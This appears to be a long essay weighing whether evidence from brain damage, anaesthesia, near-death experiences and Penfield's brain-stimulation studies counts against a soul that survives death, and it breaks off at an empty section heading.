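People hope that their character, more than their eyesight, will survive death. Gennaro and Fishman use the usual example of changed character, Phineas Gage, who they say became stubborn, impulsive and rude after an iron bar damaged his frontal lobes. The evidence is thinner than their account suggests. Most of it comes from *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head*, an address that his doctor, John Harlow, gave in 1868, twenty years after the accident.

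In September 1848 Gage, a 25-year-old railway foreman in Vermont, was packing gunpowder into a hole in the rock when his iron rod, over a metre long, struck a spark. The explosion drove the rod in under his left cheekbone and out through the top of his head. He spoke within minutes, sat up in an ox-cart on the way to his lodgings, and climbed the stairs with a little help. The next morning he recognised his mother and uncle. An infection then nearly killed him, but a month after the accident he could correctly remember recent and older events. In November he walked to a shop, asked the price of what he wanted and counted out the money accurately, though he didn't seem to care what it cost.

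Gage's employers had thought him their best foreman, but after the injury they found him so changed that they wouldn't take him back. Harlow described him as profane, impatient and obstinate, constantly making plans and dropping them. His friends said he was "no longer Gage". If Harlow was right, the injury took away Gage's steadiness but spared his memory, speech and arithmetic, which is nearly the reverse of what happened to Molaison.

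Other doctors disagreed with Harlow. The Harvard surgeon Henry Bigelow, who observed Gage for about two months, reported that he had recovered completely in body and mind. This was the common belief until 1868, according to Barker (1995) in *Phineas among the phrenologists*. Neither man was neutral, as Schleim (2022) explains in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*. Harlow leaned toward phrenology, the theory that each character trait has its own organ in the brain, and Bigelow opposed the idea that mental functions have separate locations. A doctor who met Gage in South America also found his mind unimpaired, but neither he nor Bigelow had known Gage before the accident.

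Gage's later life doesn't fit the legend either. He worked in a New Hampshire stable for about a year and a half, then spent nearly seven years in Chile, where he looked after horses and often drove a six-horse coach. Malcolm Macmillan, who has collected the surviving evidence, points out in the University of Akron's *Psychosocial Adaptation* that driving a stagecoach took considerable mental and social skill, and that Gage lived independently. Macmillan and a colleague, Matthew Lena, think the regular routine may have helped him recover. Harlow knew about Gage's time in Chile but still judged his mental recovery "only partial".

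Later writers turned Gage into a violent, drunken drifter. In the University of Akron's *The Phineas Gage story*, Macmillan traces parts of this picture to descriptions of people who had brain surgery in the 1930s, and to tall stories Gage told his young nephews and nieces. Harlow doesn't mention drinking. Schleim examined 25 journal articles about Gage and found that 23 described a personality change and 13 described behaviour like a psychopath's, such as lying or violence. Only 4 mentioned his recovery, and only 1 considered whether something besides the brain damage, such as his disfigured face, might explain his behaviour.

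Gage probably behaved differently for some time after the accident, as Schleim also thinks. The record doesn't support the claim that he became a psychopath, or that his character changed for good. Even the temporary change has several possible causes, since he had been through an infection, a coma and a terrible shock, and had lost his job. His case therefore adds little to the argument.

Tests on modern patients are much better evidence. Gennaro and Fishman cite studies in which people with ventromedial prefrontal damage judged risks badly and gave little weight to the future results of their choices. This can happen even when working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a moment, is normal, so the patients are not choosing badly merely because they lose track of the options. Some also make unusual moral judgments.

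### Anaesthesia

A critic could accept all these losses and reply that something remains after each of them, since Molaison was conscious, and so are patients who deny that they are paralysed. On this view, perhaps basic awareness belongs to a soul, and the brain only supplies it with memories and skills. General anaesthesia matters here because it takes away awareness itself, even though the heart goes on beating and the patient's memories and character return when the drug wears off.

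Olson (2021), in *The Dualist Project and the Remote-Control Objection*, compares the soul of substance dualism to a person flying a drone. Damage to the drone may blind its camera or stop it from responding to the controls, but the operator stays awake. Likewise, if the soul does the thinking and uses the brain only to sense and move, an anaesthetic should leave the patient fully conscious but unable to feel or move. Ordinary anaesthesia instead makes patients unconscious, although they occasionally experience something like this in a recognised type of accident, when the drug that paralyses the muscles works but the anaesthetic does not.

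Descartes held that the mind is always thinking, so a follower of his might say that anaesthetised patients do think but form no memory of it. This isn't absurd, since Molaison was awake all day and remembered none of it later. But consciousness usually fades by degrees, and people often remember the early stages. A lightly sedated or drunk person can report afterwards that her thoughts were muddled, not just her movements. The more people drink, the more muddled their thinking becomes. If the soul controlled the body as an operator controls a drone, tampering with the drone should not make the operator's thinking steadily worse.

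Olson thinks the dualist's best reply is to accept that the soul can't think without the brain's help. Richard Swinburne, the best-known living defender of substance dualism, accepts that the soul's functioning depends on the brain's. He compares the soul to a light bulb and the brain to its power supply. If the current stops, the bulb goes dark. Olson calls this view "electric dualism".

### Comparing three hypotheses

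Some opponents of the argument from brain damage believe in a soul that thinks unaided, as the drone's operator does, while others believe in a soul that needs the brain while it is joined to a body. Bayesian reasoning, which Gennaro and Fishman also use, estimates how much the evidence counts against each view by comparing how probable that evidence would be if each hypothesis were true.

Suppose, for illustration, that selective mental loss after brain damage has a probability of 0.95 if the mind depends on the brain, 0.05 if a soul thinks unaided, and 0.95 if a soul needs the brain while embodied. Such loss would then favour dependence over an unaided soul by 19 to 1 (0.95/0.05), but not over a soul that needs the brain while embodied, because those two probabilities are equal.

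To find what someone should believe after seeing the evidence, we multiply her starting probability for each hypothesis by the figure for that hypothesis, then scale the results to add up to 100%. The table shows this calculation for two people. Ann starts out thinking the three hypotheses are equally likely. Ben starts out evenly divided between dependence and a soul, and thinks a soul, if there is one, would most likely think unaided.

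| Hypothesis | Probability of selective loss if true | Ann before | Ann after | Ben before | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mind depends on the brain | 0.95 | 33.3% | 48.7% | 50% | 80.5% |
| A soul thinks unaided | 0.05 | 33.3% | 2.6% | 40% | 3.4% |
| A soul needs the brain while embodied | 0.95 | 33.3% | 48.7% | 10% | 16.1% |

Ann and Ben should both more or less give up the idea of an unaided soul. Ann is left evenly split between the other two hypotheses. Ben's total confidence in the two kinds of soul falls from 50% to 19.5%, but his confidence in an embodied soul that needs its brain rises in proportion to his confidence in dependence, remaining one-fifth as large.

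The result against the unaided soul doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. The mind could depend on the brain without damage causing selective losses, since every ability might have been spread evenly through the brain's tissue. If we lower the first figure to 0.5 for that reason, the evidence still favours dependence by 10 to 1. But we shouldn't multiply the odds of 19 to 1 together for the four kinds of case to get 130,321 to 1, because someone who already knows that brain damage destroys memory should be less surprised to learn that it impairs judgement.

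The parapsychologist John Palmer, quoted in The Secular Frontier, objected that dualists predict correlations between mind and brain as much as materialists do. He is right about a soul while it is in a body. Augustine replied that any hypothesis can fit the facts if its supporters keep adding assumptions. He expects two separate things to work largely independently unless someone adds a special reason why they shouldn't. His *Dualism and the Afterlife*, on the Brains Blog, gives the example of the drug PCP, which can disturb a person's moral judgement. It compares a soul that always behaves as if it depended on the brain to Gosse's young earth, created with fossils already in it.

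William Hasker replies that Augustine has only a hunch about how far two interacting things can depend on each other. A mathematician is distinct from her computer, yet a fault in the computer can spoil her results. But she could notice the fault and check the sum on paper. A person who denies that her arm is paralysed, or who can't think straight on PCP, is more like a mathematician who loses her grasp of arithmetic whenever the computer breaks down. To fit the evidence, the dualist has to suppose a very close connection between mind and brain. That hypothesis predicts the losses, but it is more specific, and she has to defend it as plausible in the first place.

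Hasker believes that a dualist can accommodate the evidence from brain damage. He defends emergent dualism, the view that the brain produces a soul as it develops. He says that he worked this view out in 1974 for reasons unconnected with brain damage, and that Karl Popper and Peter Unger held much the same view without believing in an afterlife. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the view was invented to protect belief in the soul from the evidence. In his review of *The Myth of an Afterlife* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he calls it "crystal clear" that mental function depends closely on the brain in normal life. He thinks this is a problem for Cartesian dualists, and that Thomists must give up the claim that rational thought has no bodily organ.

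The remaining dispute is about how plausible the two hypotheses were before considering the evidence from patients. Physicalists can argue that the embodied soul is an extra entity that predicts nothing new about any living person. Olson adds that if brain activity is enough to cause thought, dualists must explain why the soul thinks and the brain doesn't. *Saving Our Souls From Materialism* argues that dualism is no less simple than physicalism, and that dualists have no reason to expect the mind to depend less on the brain than we observe. Hasker also appeals to theism, because anyone who already believes in God has more reason to expect life after death.

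Augustine would rather set general beliefs aside and go by the data. But the data don't distinguish physicalism from dualism, and his preference for the simpler hypothesis isn't based on findings about patients either. On simplicity alone, the physicalist has the better case, and the dualist needs an independent reason to believe in a soul.

### Survival of death

Gennaro and Fishman say the evidence proves "beyond a reasonable doubt" that no disembodied soul, with the features that make someone the person she is, survives the death of the brain. That conclusion is reasonable for a soul that thinks by its own power, but too strong for a soul that needs the brain only while embodied, since every patient in the studies was alive.

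A dualist who says the soul depends on the brain as a bulb depends on its power supply can't argue that the soul will survive death simply because it never needed the brain. On this view, death should stop the soul from working unless something intervenes. Olson points out that if a soul also has a purely mental nature, as Swinburne believes, it would have no nature left without a mental life, so it is hard to see how it could exist at all. Swinburne answers that the dependence is only a law of nature, which might not apply after death, or that God could supply what the brain used to. Hasker similarly suggests that God might provide a replacement brain. These things are possible, but they require a change in the natural order.

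Emergent dualism faces a difficulty because a soul produced by a brain might be expected to perish with it. *William Hasker at the Bridge of Death* (2008) argues that Hasker escapes this only by abandoning emergence for a more traditional dualism. Olson describes a "cooperative" dualism, on which soul and body produce thought together, as two singers produce a duet. This explains well why anaesthesia stops thought, since a duet stops if one singer loses her voice. But for the same reason the soul couldn't think alone after death, so believing in this kind of soul gives no more hope of a conscious afterlife than physicalism does.

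Brain damage also raises the question of which mind would survive death. Gennaro and Fishman ask whether someone with severe amnesia at the end of life would still have it in the next. Believers usually expect such damage to be repaired. For someone who has lost old memories, that might mean restoring them. But Molaison formed almost no lasting memories of the decades he lived after his operation. To give him memories of those years, God would need a record of them from somewhere other than Molaison's own memory.

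## Could the brain be an instrument that a soul uses?

A believer in the soul can accept every finding about brain damage and still deny that the soul is harmed. According to the instrument theory, a stroke damages something the soul uses to perceive, speak and act, much as breaking a violin stops a violinist from playing it but doesn't take away her skill. Defenders of the theory have developed three versions, which differ over what happens to the injured person's mind.

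| Version | When the brain is damaged | At death |
|---|---|---|
| Intact mind | The mind is unharmed, but it loses information from the body or can't express itself | The mind carries on without the body |
| Filter | The brain limits the mind, so damage changes how much of it gets through | The limits disappear |
| Embodied dependence | The mind itself is impaired, because a soul in a body needs a brain to think | The need for a brain ends |

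### Prisms, windows and laptops

The Harvard psychologist and philosopher William James gave the classic statement of the filter theory in a lecture published as *Human Immortality* (1898). James granted his opponents that thought is a function of the brain, and then asked what "function" means. A kettle has the function of producing steam, and if the brain produces thought in that way, thought ends when the brain does. But a prism only bends and separates light from elsewhere, and the keys of an organ only open the pipes that shape air into notes. If the brain works like a prism or an organ, a person's consciousness could vary with her brain in every detail and vanish from this world at her death, while its source carried on.

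James thought science could establish only that consciousness changes when the brain changes. In his view, production and transmission were both guesses about what lies behind this pattern, and nobody could explain how either worked.

The Cambridge philosopher J.M.E. McTaggart argued in *Some Dogmas of Religion* (1906) that a self may need a brain to think only while it has a body. He compared the self to a man shut in a house, who can see the sky only if the windows are transparent. It would be rash to conclude that the man couldn't see the sky if he walked outside. McTaggart also pointed out that a bad toothache can make abstract thought impossible, though nobody needs the tooth to think.

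Gennaro and Fishman quote a more modern comparison that the philosopher Stephen Braude published in 2003. A laptop can run on mains power or on its battery. Mains power may give it a brighter screen, but also exposes it to surges that can impair it or shut it down. Braude suggests that having a body is like being plugged in, in that it helps the mind in some ways and makes it vulnerable in others, and that the mind might work without it.

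### Lost memories and changed characters

The intact-mind version is true of some patients. People with locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a brainstem stroke, are conscious and can think, but most can move only their eyes. They can tell us they are conscious by blinking.

In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), the philosopher C.D. Broad argued that amnesia is more than a loss of the power to express memories. Suppose a man can't remember certain events after a head injury. If he had lost only that power, he would still remember the events and be lying when he says he doesn't. And if his memories come back, he notices a change in what he remembers, not just in what he can tell people.

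A defender could say that the man's general power of memory survives, and that the injury hides some past events from it, as a blindfold hides objects from someone with good eyes. Broad replied that the mind would then have only very general capacities, and every particular use of them would depend on the body.

Broad's other example was a cheerful, kind man who becomes gloomy and murderous after an injury. If the man's mind hasn't changed, his brain must be making him express kindness by attacking people with carving knives. We could then never know anyone's character, since a lifelong philanthropist might be full of malice that his brain makes him express by giving money away. Given the evidence about Phineas Gage, we shouldn't assume that injuries often change people so dramatically, but Broad's argument needs only a real change of character, even a modest one. He concluded that what the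 instrument theory leaves of the mind is too vague to be called a mind.

Gennaro and Fishman add that dualists usually rely on how the mind seems from the inside. But to defend the claim that brain damage leaves the mind intact, dualists must tell a woman who finds her own thoughts confused that they are really clear.

A comparison by the contemporary philosopher J.P. Moreland, in *Has Neuroscience Undermined Warrant For Believing In The Soul?*, has the same weakness. He describes a driver locked in a car that can only turn right because its steering wheel is broken. The driver depends on the car but is distinct from it. The example fits paralysis but not memory loss, since a broken steering wheel doesn't make a driver forget his children. Moreland accepts that brain damage can keep people from recalling memories, so his own view is closer to embodied dependence than his example suggests.

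### Does damage ever free the mind?

If the brain holds the mind back, as the filter theory claims, Gennaro and Fishman argue that we should expect brain damage to improve people's mental abilities, but it usually harms them. There are exceptions, such as the few people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease of the front and sides of the brain, who begin to paint with real skill for the first time. They gain this ability while losing language or judgement, and a possible physical explanation is that the disease damages brain areas that normally restrain others. To support the filter theory, a gain would have to be one that the remaining brain tissue could not explain.

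James's version doesn't predict such gains. He thought the barrier to consciousness was lowest when the brain was fully active and higher during heavy sleep, so he could expect a damaged brain to let less consciousness through. This protects his theory from the evidence of brain damage, but it also means that in ordinary life he expected the same things physicalists expect.

James thought that the two theories differed in how well they explained some unusual cases. He believed that some reports of premonitions, apparitions of dying people and mediums with secret knowledge were true. If the brain produces all our thoughts from what the senses supply, it is hard to see where such knowledge could come from. On the transmission theory, the knowledge already exists beyond the brain, and an unusual drop in the barrier lets it in. Unlike the rival theory, James's theory therefore predicts that people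 sometimes know things they could not have learned through their senses. Researchers who study near-death experiences have since tested a similar claim.

The filter theory also makes it unclear who survives death. James recognised that our limitations seem to make us who we are. If the brain supplies those limitations, perhaps only a larger consciousness would remain after death, with nothing of the individual in it. James reported that many critics had made this objection, and in the preface to the second edition of *Human Immortality* he replied that his theory was compatible with survival "in fully individualized form", with every memory and affection preserved. That is possible, but only if the person's memories and affections are stored somewhere besides the brain. An amnesiac's lost memories would then still exist, and we would need to know why her damaged brain can't receive them.

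### A need that ends at death

The embodied-dependence version fits all the evidence from brain-damaged patients, because it agrees with physicalism about living people. Gennaro and Fishman object that no imaginable finding about the brain could then count against it. They also say Braude treats the mere possibility of survival as a reason to believe in it.

The laptop comparison has a problem too. We know that laptops can run on batteries because we have unplugged them and seen them keep working, but nobody has an undisputed example of a mind working without a brain. A battery is also a physical source of power, whereas a disembodied soul is supposed to need nothing physical. McTaggart's house has a similar weakness, since we expect the man to see the sky from the garden only because people have seen the sky from gardens.

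Moreland replies that physicalists are no better off. He calls physicalism, property dualism and substance dualism "empirically equivalent", meaning they fit the same observations. If certain brain cells must fire before someone can feel empathy, a physicalist can say that the firing is the empathy, a property dualist that it causes a non-physical feeling in the brain, and a substance dualist that it causes a feeling in the soul. Neuroscientists can show that the feeling depends on the firing, but in Moreland's view they can't show which description is correct.

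But evidence that fits both views equally well is no reason to believe in a soul. Moreland accepts that we must then turn to considerations such as explanatory power and simplicity, and simplicity favours physicalism. James tried to make the two sides equal in another way, by arguing that it is as hard to understand how a brain could produce consciousness as how it could transmit it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the brain produces consciousness as a separate thing, but identity theorists think consciousness is itself a brain process.

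McTaggart admitted that if matter exists independently of minds, the wish for a unified picture of the world creates a very strong tendency to regard the self as an activity of the body. He answered that matter is only an appearance to the minds that observe it. Most modern dualists believe that matter does exist independently, so they can use his window analogy but not his reason for resisting materialism.

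Broad suggested a compromise, in which a mind might be a compound of a living body and a "psychic factor", neither of which is a mind by itself, just as salt is a compound of two elements that are nothing like salt. This explains why brain damage can change memory and character. But if the psychic factor outlasted the body, it might not be a person, just as sodium is not salt. Broad therefore distinguished the survival of a person, who goes on having experiences and pursuing aims, from the mere persistence of some part of her. He conceded that his theory was more complex than its rival, and that accepting it would be foolish unless it explained facts that the rival could not. He thought séances had provided some such facts. Today's defenders more often appeal to patients whose minds seem to do more than their brains should allow.

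### Awareness in patients who can't respond

In 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues published a brain scan of a 23-year-old woman diagnosed as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware, after a road accident. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each request produced activity in the same brain areas as in healthy volunteers. In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and others reported using this method with 54 patients with severe brain injuries. Five could follow the instructions, and one of them answered questions about his life by imagining one scene for "yes" and the other for "no".

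Yelena Bodien and her colleagues published a much larger study in 2024. They used fMRI, EEG or both to test 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, and 60 of them (25%) followed instructions with their brain activity. Only 38% of the 112 patients who could visibly respond did so, so the method probably misses many people who are aware.

These results show that a person can be conscious when nothing in her behaviour suggests it, so a believer in the soul can fairly say that doctors were wrong to treat an unresponsive body as a sign of an absent mind. But the researchers detected consciousness in these patients by finding organised brain activity, so the patients are not examples of minds working without matching activity in the brain. Better evidence for the instrument theory would be a patient who recovered and accurately described a conversation held at her bedside while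 recordings showed that her brain was not responding to speech.

### Lucidity shortly before death

Relatives and nurses sometimes report that a person with advanced dementia who had been silent or confused for months suddenly recognised her family, talked sensibly about the past, and died soon afterwards. The biologist Michael Nahm named this "terminal lucidity" in 2009. In 2021 Alexander Batthyány and Bruce Greyson published 124 such reports about people with dementia. Observers said that more than 80% of the patients had regained their memory, their sense of where they were and their ability to talk. Most died within hours or days.

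Dualists argue that if dementia had destroyed these people's memories along with their brain tissue, the memories could not have come back. They take the memories' return to suggest that the mind was still intact but obstructed by the failing brain, and that something removed the obstruction near death.

Physicalists can reply that the return shows only that the memories were still there, and that they may have been in the brain. Even a diseased brain can store a memory that its owner can't recall. In 2016 Susumu Tonegawa's group at MIT trained mice with a condition modelled on early Alzheimer's disease, and the mice later failed to remember the training. When the researchers used light to activate the cells that had been active during the training, the mice behaved as if they remembered it. This doesn't explain how people with advanced dementia could recover without treatment, which nobody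 yet understands.

The reports are also weak evidence. Batthyány and Greyson collected them from witnesses after the event, and people are more likely to report a remarkable farewell than a brief clear moment on an ordinary afternoon, so we can't use the reports to estimate how common these episodes are. To support the instrument theory, researchers would have to test a patient's memory during an episode and then show that she had lost the brain tissue needed for memory, rather than rely on what relatives and carers remember.

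### Near-death experiences

When the heart stops, blood stops reaching the brain, and the electrical activity that EEG detects usually fades within about half a minute. Some revived patients say they felt deep peace, saw a bright light, left their bodies or met other beings. Martial, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences*, put the proportion at 10–23% of cardiac arrest survivors. Some researchers think these experiences count against physicalism. Pehlivanova and Greyson (2025), in *Near-Death Experiences*, ask whether they challenge the assumption that consciousness comes only from brain activity and ends at death.

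Sam Parnia, a resuscitation specialist, has led the two best-known attempts to study the question as cardiac arrests happen, rather than by collecting stories years later. For the first AWARE study ("awareness during resuscitation"), published in 2014, hospitals put up shelves holding images visible only from near the ceiling. *AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues, 2023) describes the second study, which used a computer to show an image and headphones to play sounds during resuscitation at 25 hospitals. The researchers also recorded some patients' brain activity and oxygen levels.

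| | AWARE (2014) | AWARE II (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests in hospital | 2,060 | 567 |
| Survivors who completed the interviews | 101 | 28 |
| Had memories or perceptions from around the arrest | 46% | 39% (11 people) |
| Had a near-death experience | 9% | 21% (6 people) |
| Identified the hidden image | None | None |
| Identified the sound | Not tested in this way | 1 person |

In the first study, two people, 2% of those interviewed, recalled seeing and hearing their own resuscitation. One was a 57-year-old man whose description of the staff and of a defibrillator's spoken instructions matched the records. Parnia's team estimated that he was aware for up to three minutes, at a time when they would have expected his brain not to be working. His case offers the strongest support for belief in a soul in either study. However, neither patient was in a room with a shelf, so neither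 could have seen a hidden image. The man might also have heard a good deal with his eyes closed, and chest compressions push some blood to the brain. *What happens in the brain when we die?* points out that the researchers didn't explicitly exclude people who had pieced their memories together afterwards using expectations and general knowledge.

The brain recordings in the second study don't support the idea that a mind can work without a brain. Patients' brain oxygen levels were very low, averaging 43%, but Parnia and his colleagues sometimes detected delta, theta and alpha waves as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation. They consider these waves consistent with consciousness. *The dying-moment dream hypothesis* describes them more cautiously as intermittent, organised low-frequency activity in some patients. Slow waves of this kind also occur in deep sleep, so they don't prove that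 anyone was conscious. Any consciousness they do reflect occurred in brains that had begun to work again.

The study also has no brain recordings from the people who reported near-death experiences. According to NYU Langone, Parnia's hospital, only 85 of the 567 patients had EEG monitoring. According to an online summary of *AWAreness during REsuscitation*, only 2 of the 28 people interviewed had EEG data, and neither was among the six with a near-death experience.

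### Physiological explanations

Martial and colleagues propose that near-death experiences come from several changes in an endangered brain. As blood flow falls, oxygen drops, carbon dioxide builds up and the brain becomes more acidic. Nerve cells become easier to excite and release large amounts of signalling chemicals. In suffocating rats, serotonin rose to 100–200 times its usual level. The researchers suggest that serotonin could calm a person through one type of receptor and cause hallucinations through another. Endorphins could add to the feeling of peace, and noradrenaline could fix the experience in memory. *Between life and death* describes another possible cause, a burst of fast, highly coordinated brain activity in rats during the first 30 seconds after the heart stops.

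The most persuasive part of their case is that people have very similar experiences when they faint, narrowly avoid a traffic accident or take certain drugs. These seem to be about as common as the experiences of people in real danger. A 2024 study of healthy volunteers who fainted found that some had dream-like experiences resembling near-death ones, and that richer experiences went with stronger delta and theta waves. A soul starting to leave the body can't explain these experiences, since the volunteers were never close to death.

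Greyson and Pehlivanova criticise the model in a paper summarised in UVA Health's *New Model Fails to Explain Near-Death Experiences, Scientists Say*. They say that hallucinations in neurological illness usually involve one sense and soon fade, whereas near-death experiences involve sight, hearing, smell and touch, and people remember them vividly for decades. They also argue that the out-of-body feelings surgeons have produced with electrodes are unlike the spontaneous ones. Dreams also involve several senses, but these are real gaps, and Martial and colleagues acknowledge that no study has fully reproduced an out-of-body experience.

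Much of the physiological evidence comes from animals, which can't report what they experience. In his 2026 letter *Reappraising the claims of evolutionary continuity between thanatosis and near-death experiences*, Delgado-Ron questions the idea that near-death experiences evolved from the way some animals play dead. He notes that nobody has confirmed that any animal has these experiences, or found a specific pattern of brain activity behind them in people. Martial and colleagues agree that nobody knows whether the experiences happen before, during or after the cardiac arrest.

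The review excludes dualist theories partly because neuroscientists take it as a basic principle that experience comes from the brain. That is a reasonable starting point for a medical review, but it can't be used to refute someone who doubts the principle. A better reason, according to the review, is that the few studies designed to test dualist theories could not rule out ordinary explanations.

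Memory is also a problem for dualists. In the second AWARE study, 17 of the 28 people interviewed remembered nothing. A dualist can say they were conscious but their brains didn't record it. Yet if only a working brain can record an experience, the people who do remember must have had working brains when they stored the memory. If the soul can instead bring back memories from when the brain had stopped, it is hard to see why it can't do the same for an amnesiac whose brain is mostly healthy.

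### Has anyone obtained the decisive result?

The best evidence for the instrument theory would be accurate knowledge that could not have reached a patient's brain through the senses, such as the content of an image visible only from the ceiling. The patient would have to describe the image before anyone told her about it, and the researchers would have to choose it at random and keep it secret from the staff. If several patients did this at different hospitals, physicalists would have a serious problem.

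Nobody has obtained this result. The one person in AWARE II who identified the sound does not count, because the sound came through headphones to ears that may have been working. The same applies to *Quantum evidence of nonlocal consciousness during clinical death*, which reports that some patients recalled sounds played during their arrests. If that is correct, it suggests that hearing can continue during an arrest, but it is not evidence about whether hearing needs a brain.

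Supporters have collected many stories of patients who accurately described distant or hidden events. *The veridical Near-Death Experience Scale* (Tressoldi, Greyson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to rate the strength of such cases. Eleven people and three AI models used it to rate 17 cases, and their agreement on whether the evidence was fairly strong or fairly weak exceeded 75% in 14 of them. But raters can agree about how impressive a written report is without knowing whether it is accurate. Interviewers can also influence what people report. The review *Near-death experiences after cardiac arrest* found that published descriptions often echoed the wording of the questionnaire instead of the patients' own words.

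The failure to identify the images is only weak evidence against a soul, because so few people could have seen them. In each AWARE study, about 5% of cardiac arrests led to a completed interview, and in the first about 2% of those interviewed said they had seen their resuscitation. At those rates, researchers would need roughly 500 interviews, and so about 10,000 arrests with an image in place, to find ten people who could test the claim. It may be more practical to study operations in which surgeons cool the patient and deliberately stop the circulation, since doctors then know exactly when blood flow stops. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* is an early study of whether such research is feasible.

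## What does electrical stimulation of the brain evoke, and what does it fail to evoke?

Surgeons have used electrical stimulation of the brain to make conscious patients move, see lights, smell things, feel afraid and seem to relive the past. Some dualists argue for a soul on the grounds that no surgeon has ever made a patient reason in this way. They conclude that the brain does not do our reasoning.

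### Penfield's awake patients

Wilder Penfield (1891–1976), who founded the Montreal Neurological Institute, operated on people with epilepsy. The brain has no pain sensors, so he could open the skull under local anaesthetic and keep the patient awake. He touched the surface of the brain with an electrode, and the patient told him what she noticed. If stimulating a point set off the feelings that usually began her seizures, that helped him find the tissue to remove. If it moved her hand or stopped her speaking, he tried to leave that area alone. According to the encyclopedia article *Penfield, Wilder Graves*, he treated 750 patients between 1928 and 1953.

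Baldwin (1952), in *Functional Representation in the Temporal Lobe of Man*, used Penfield's records of 157 temporal lobe operations. Staff wrote down the patients' answers word for word. Baldwin sorted their reported experiences into recollections, hallucinations, emotions and illusions. By illusions he meant sudden changes in how the present seemed, such as a feeling that everything was familiar.

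W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* describes a patient who saw robbers coming with guns, and another who heard a Beethoven symphony and accused Penfield of turning on a radio. According to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a few patients felt that they were back in a moment from their past. The scene vanished when Penfield stopped the current and returned when he started it again.

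Penfield took such reports as evidence that the brain keeps a detailed record of experience. Later researchers have doubted this. *Memory scrutinized through electrical brain stimulation* (2017), a review of eighty years of cases, found that most evoked memories had little detail and only a few were of particular events. Sjöberg (2022), in *Brain stimulation and elicited memories*, argues that many may be new mental events that patients mistake for memories, partly because of how the surgeon questions them. Most of the positive responses in Baldwin's study came from patients with small areas of damage in the temporal lobe, and he suspected that the epilepsy made a response easier to get. Even so, the current clearly produced rich experiences in some patients.

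### Penfield's dualism and Egnor's argument

Penfield's patients usually knew that the experiences came from the surgeon. The patient who heard the symphony was still aware enough of the operating room to suspect that a radio was hidden there. Penfield called this "double consciousness", and it suggested to him that the electrode affected only part of the mind while another part observed.

In *The electrode, the brain and the mind* (1972), a lecture from 1970, Penfield advised scientists to reserve judgement about the ultimate nature of things. But he also said that they could speak only in "the language of dualism", and that brain and mind interact to determine behaviour. By *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975) he had come to think dualism the more reasonable view, partly because he had found no place in the cortex where stimulation made a patient believe or decide anything.

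Penfield thought the mind needed the brain in ordinary life. In the Munich lecture he described "a special mechanism for the mind" in the brain. If an epileptic discharge stopped this mechanism, the patient lost consciousness but could go on moving like an automaton. His dualism was therefore close to the embodied-dependence version of the instrument theory.

Michael Egnor, a neurosurgeon at Stony Brook, and the journalist Denyse O'Leary have revived Penfield's argument in *The Immortal Mind* (2025). In *How a Neurosurgeon Showed That Abstract Thought Is Immaterial*, Egnor argues roughly as follows.

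1. Penfield stimulated the brains of awake patients about 1.1 million times. He evoked movements, perceptions, emotions and memories, but never an abstract thought.
2. If the brain produced abstract thought, some of those stimulations would have evoked it.
3. So the brain does not produce abstract thought.

Egnor makes the same claim about the will. Like Aquinas, he concludes that intellect and will are immaterial powers of the soul, while sensation and memory belong to the body. This claim is more specific than Descartes's and does not conflict with most of what surgeons have found.

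Double consciousness, in which Penfield's patients observed the experiences his electrode evoked, is weak support for a separate soul. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in Discover's *We Really Are Sorry, But Your Soul is Still Dead*, points out that drugs can affect the part of the mind that observes. People who take enough scopolamine may talk to a friend who isn't there, or try to smoke a cigarette that doesn't exist, without realising they have taken a drug. An electrode that disturbs a small area leaves the rest of the brain able to notice that something odd is happening, so physicalists should also expect double consciousness in Penfield's patients.

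### Were there really a million stimulations?

Egnor estimated the figure of 1.1 million stimulations rather than taking it from Penfield's records. He assumed 1,100 operations of about eight hours each, with two stimulations a minute. That makes 960 per patient, which he rounded up to 1,000.

The estimate is almost certainly far too high, because a surgeon also has to open the skull, remove the diseased tissue and close the wound. If Penfield spent one hour of each operation stimulating at Egnor's rate, the total would be 132,000. A modern study, *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex*, reports 13,078 stimulations in 203 patients, or about 64 each, which would give about 70,000 over 1,100 operations. This is only a rough check, because surgeons' methods have changed since Penfield's time.

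Penfield's best-known published counts are much smaller, and they are of patients and points that produced an effect. In the insula, a fold of cortex hidden at the side of the brain, he got responses from 82 points in 36 patients, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*. Of the 520 patients whose temporal lobes he stimulated, 40 reported experiences such as dreams, smells and hallucinations, according to the encyclopedia article *Wilder Penfield*.

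Egnor also miscounts these cases. A critic had told him that Penfield evoked complex memories in only about 5% of cases. Egnor took 5% of 1.1 million stimulations and concluded that Penfield had activated complex brain networks 55,000 times without producing an abstract thought. But the 5% refers to patients, not stimulations. If each of the 40 patients had ten points that evoked such memories, the total would be 400.

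Correcting the count doesn't refute the argument, since 70,000 failures could still be strong evidence. How strong depends on how likely each attempt was to succeed. Suppose the brain does produce abstract thought, and each stimulation has a probability *p* of evoking a thought that the patient would notice and report. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

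| Chance of success per stimulation | Chance of no success in 70,000 | Chance of no success in 1.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 0.002% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 93% | 33% |

If the intellect is immaterial in Egnor's sense, every attempt to evoke it is certain to fail. If it is physical and each stimulation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 70,000 failures are overwhelming evidence for his view, but if the chance is 1 in a million, they are almost worthless as evidence. The attempts also weren't independent, because surgeons stimulate the same few regions in many patients. To judge the argument, we need to know what to expect from a current in the parts of the brain that are active when people think.

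### Which parts of the brain respond?

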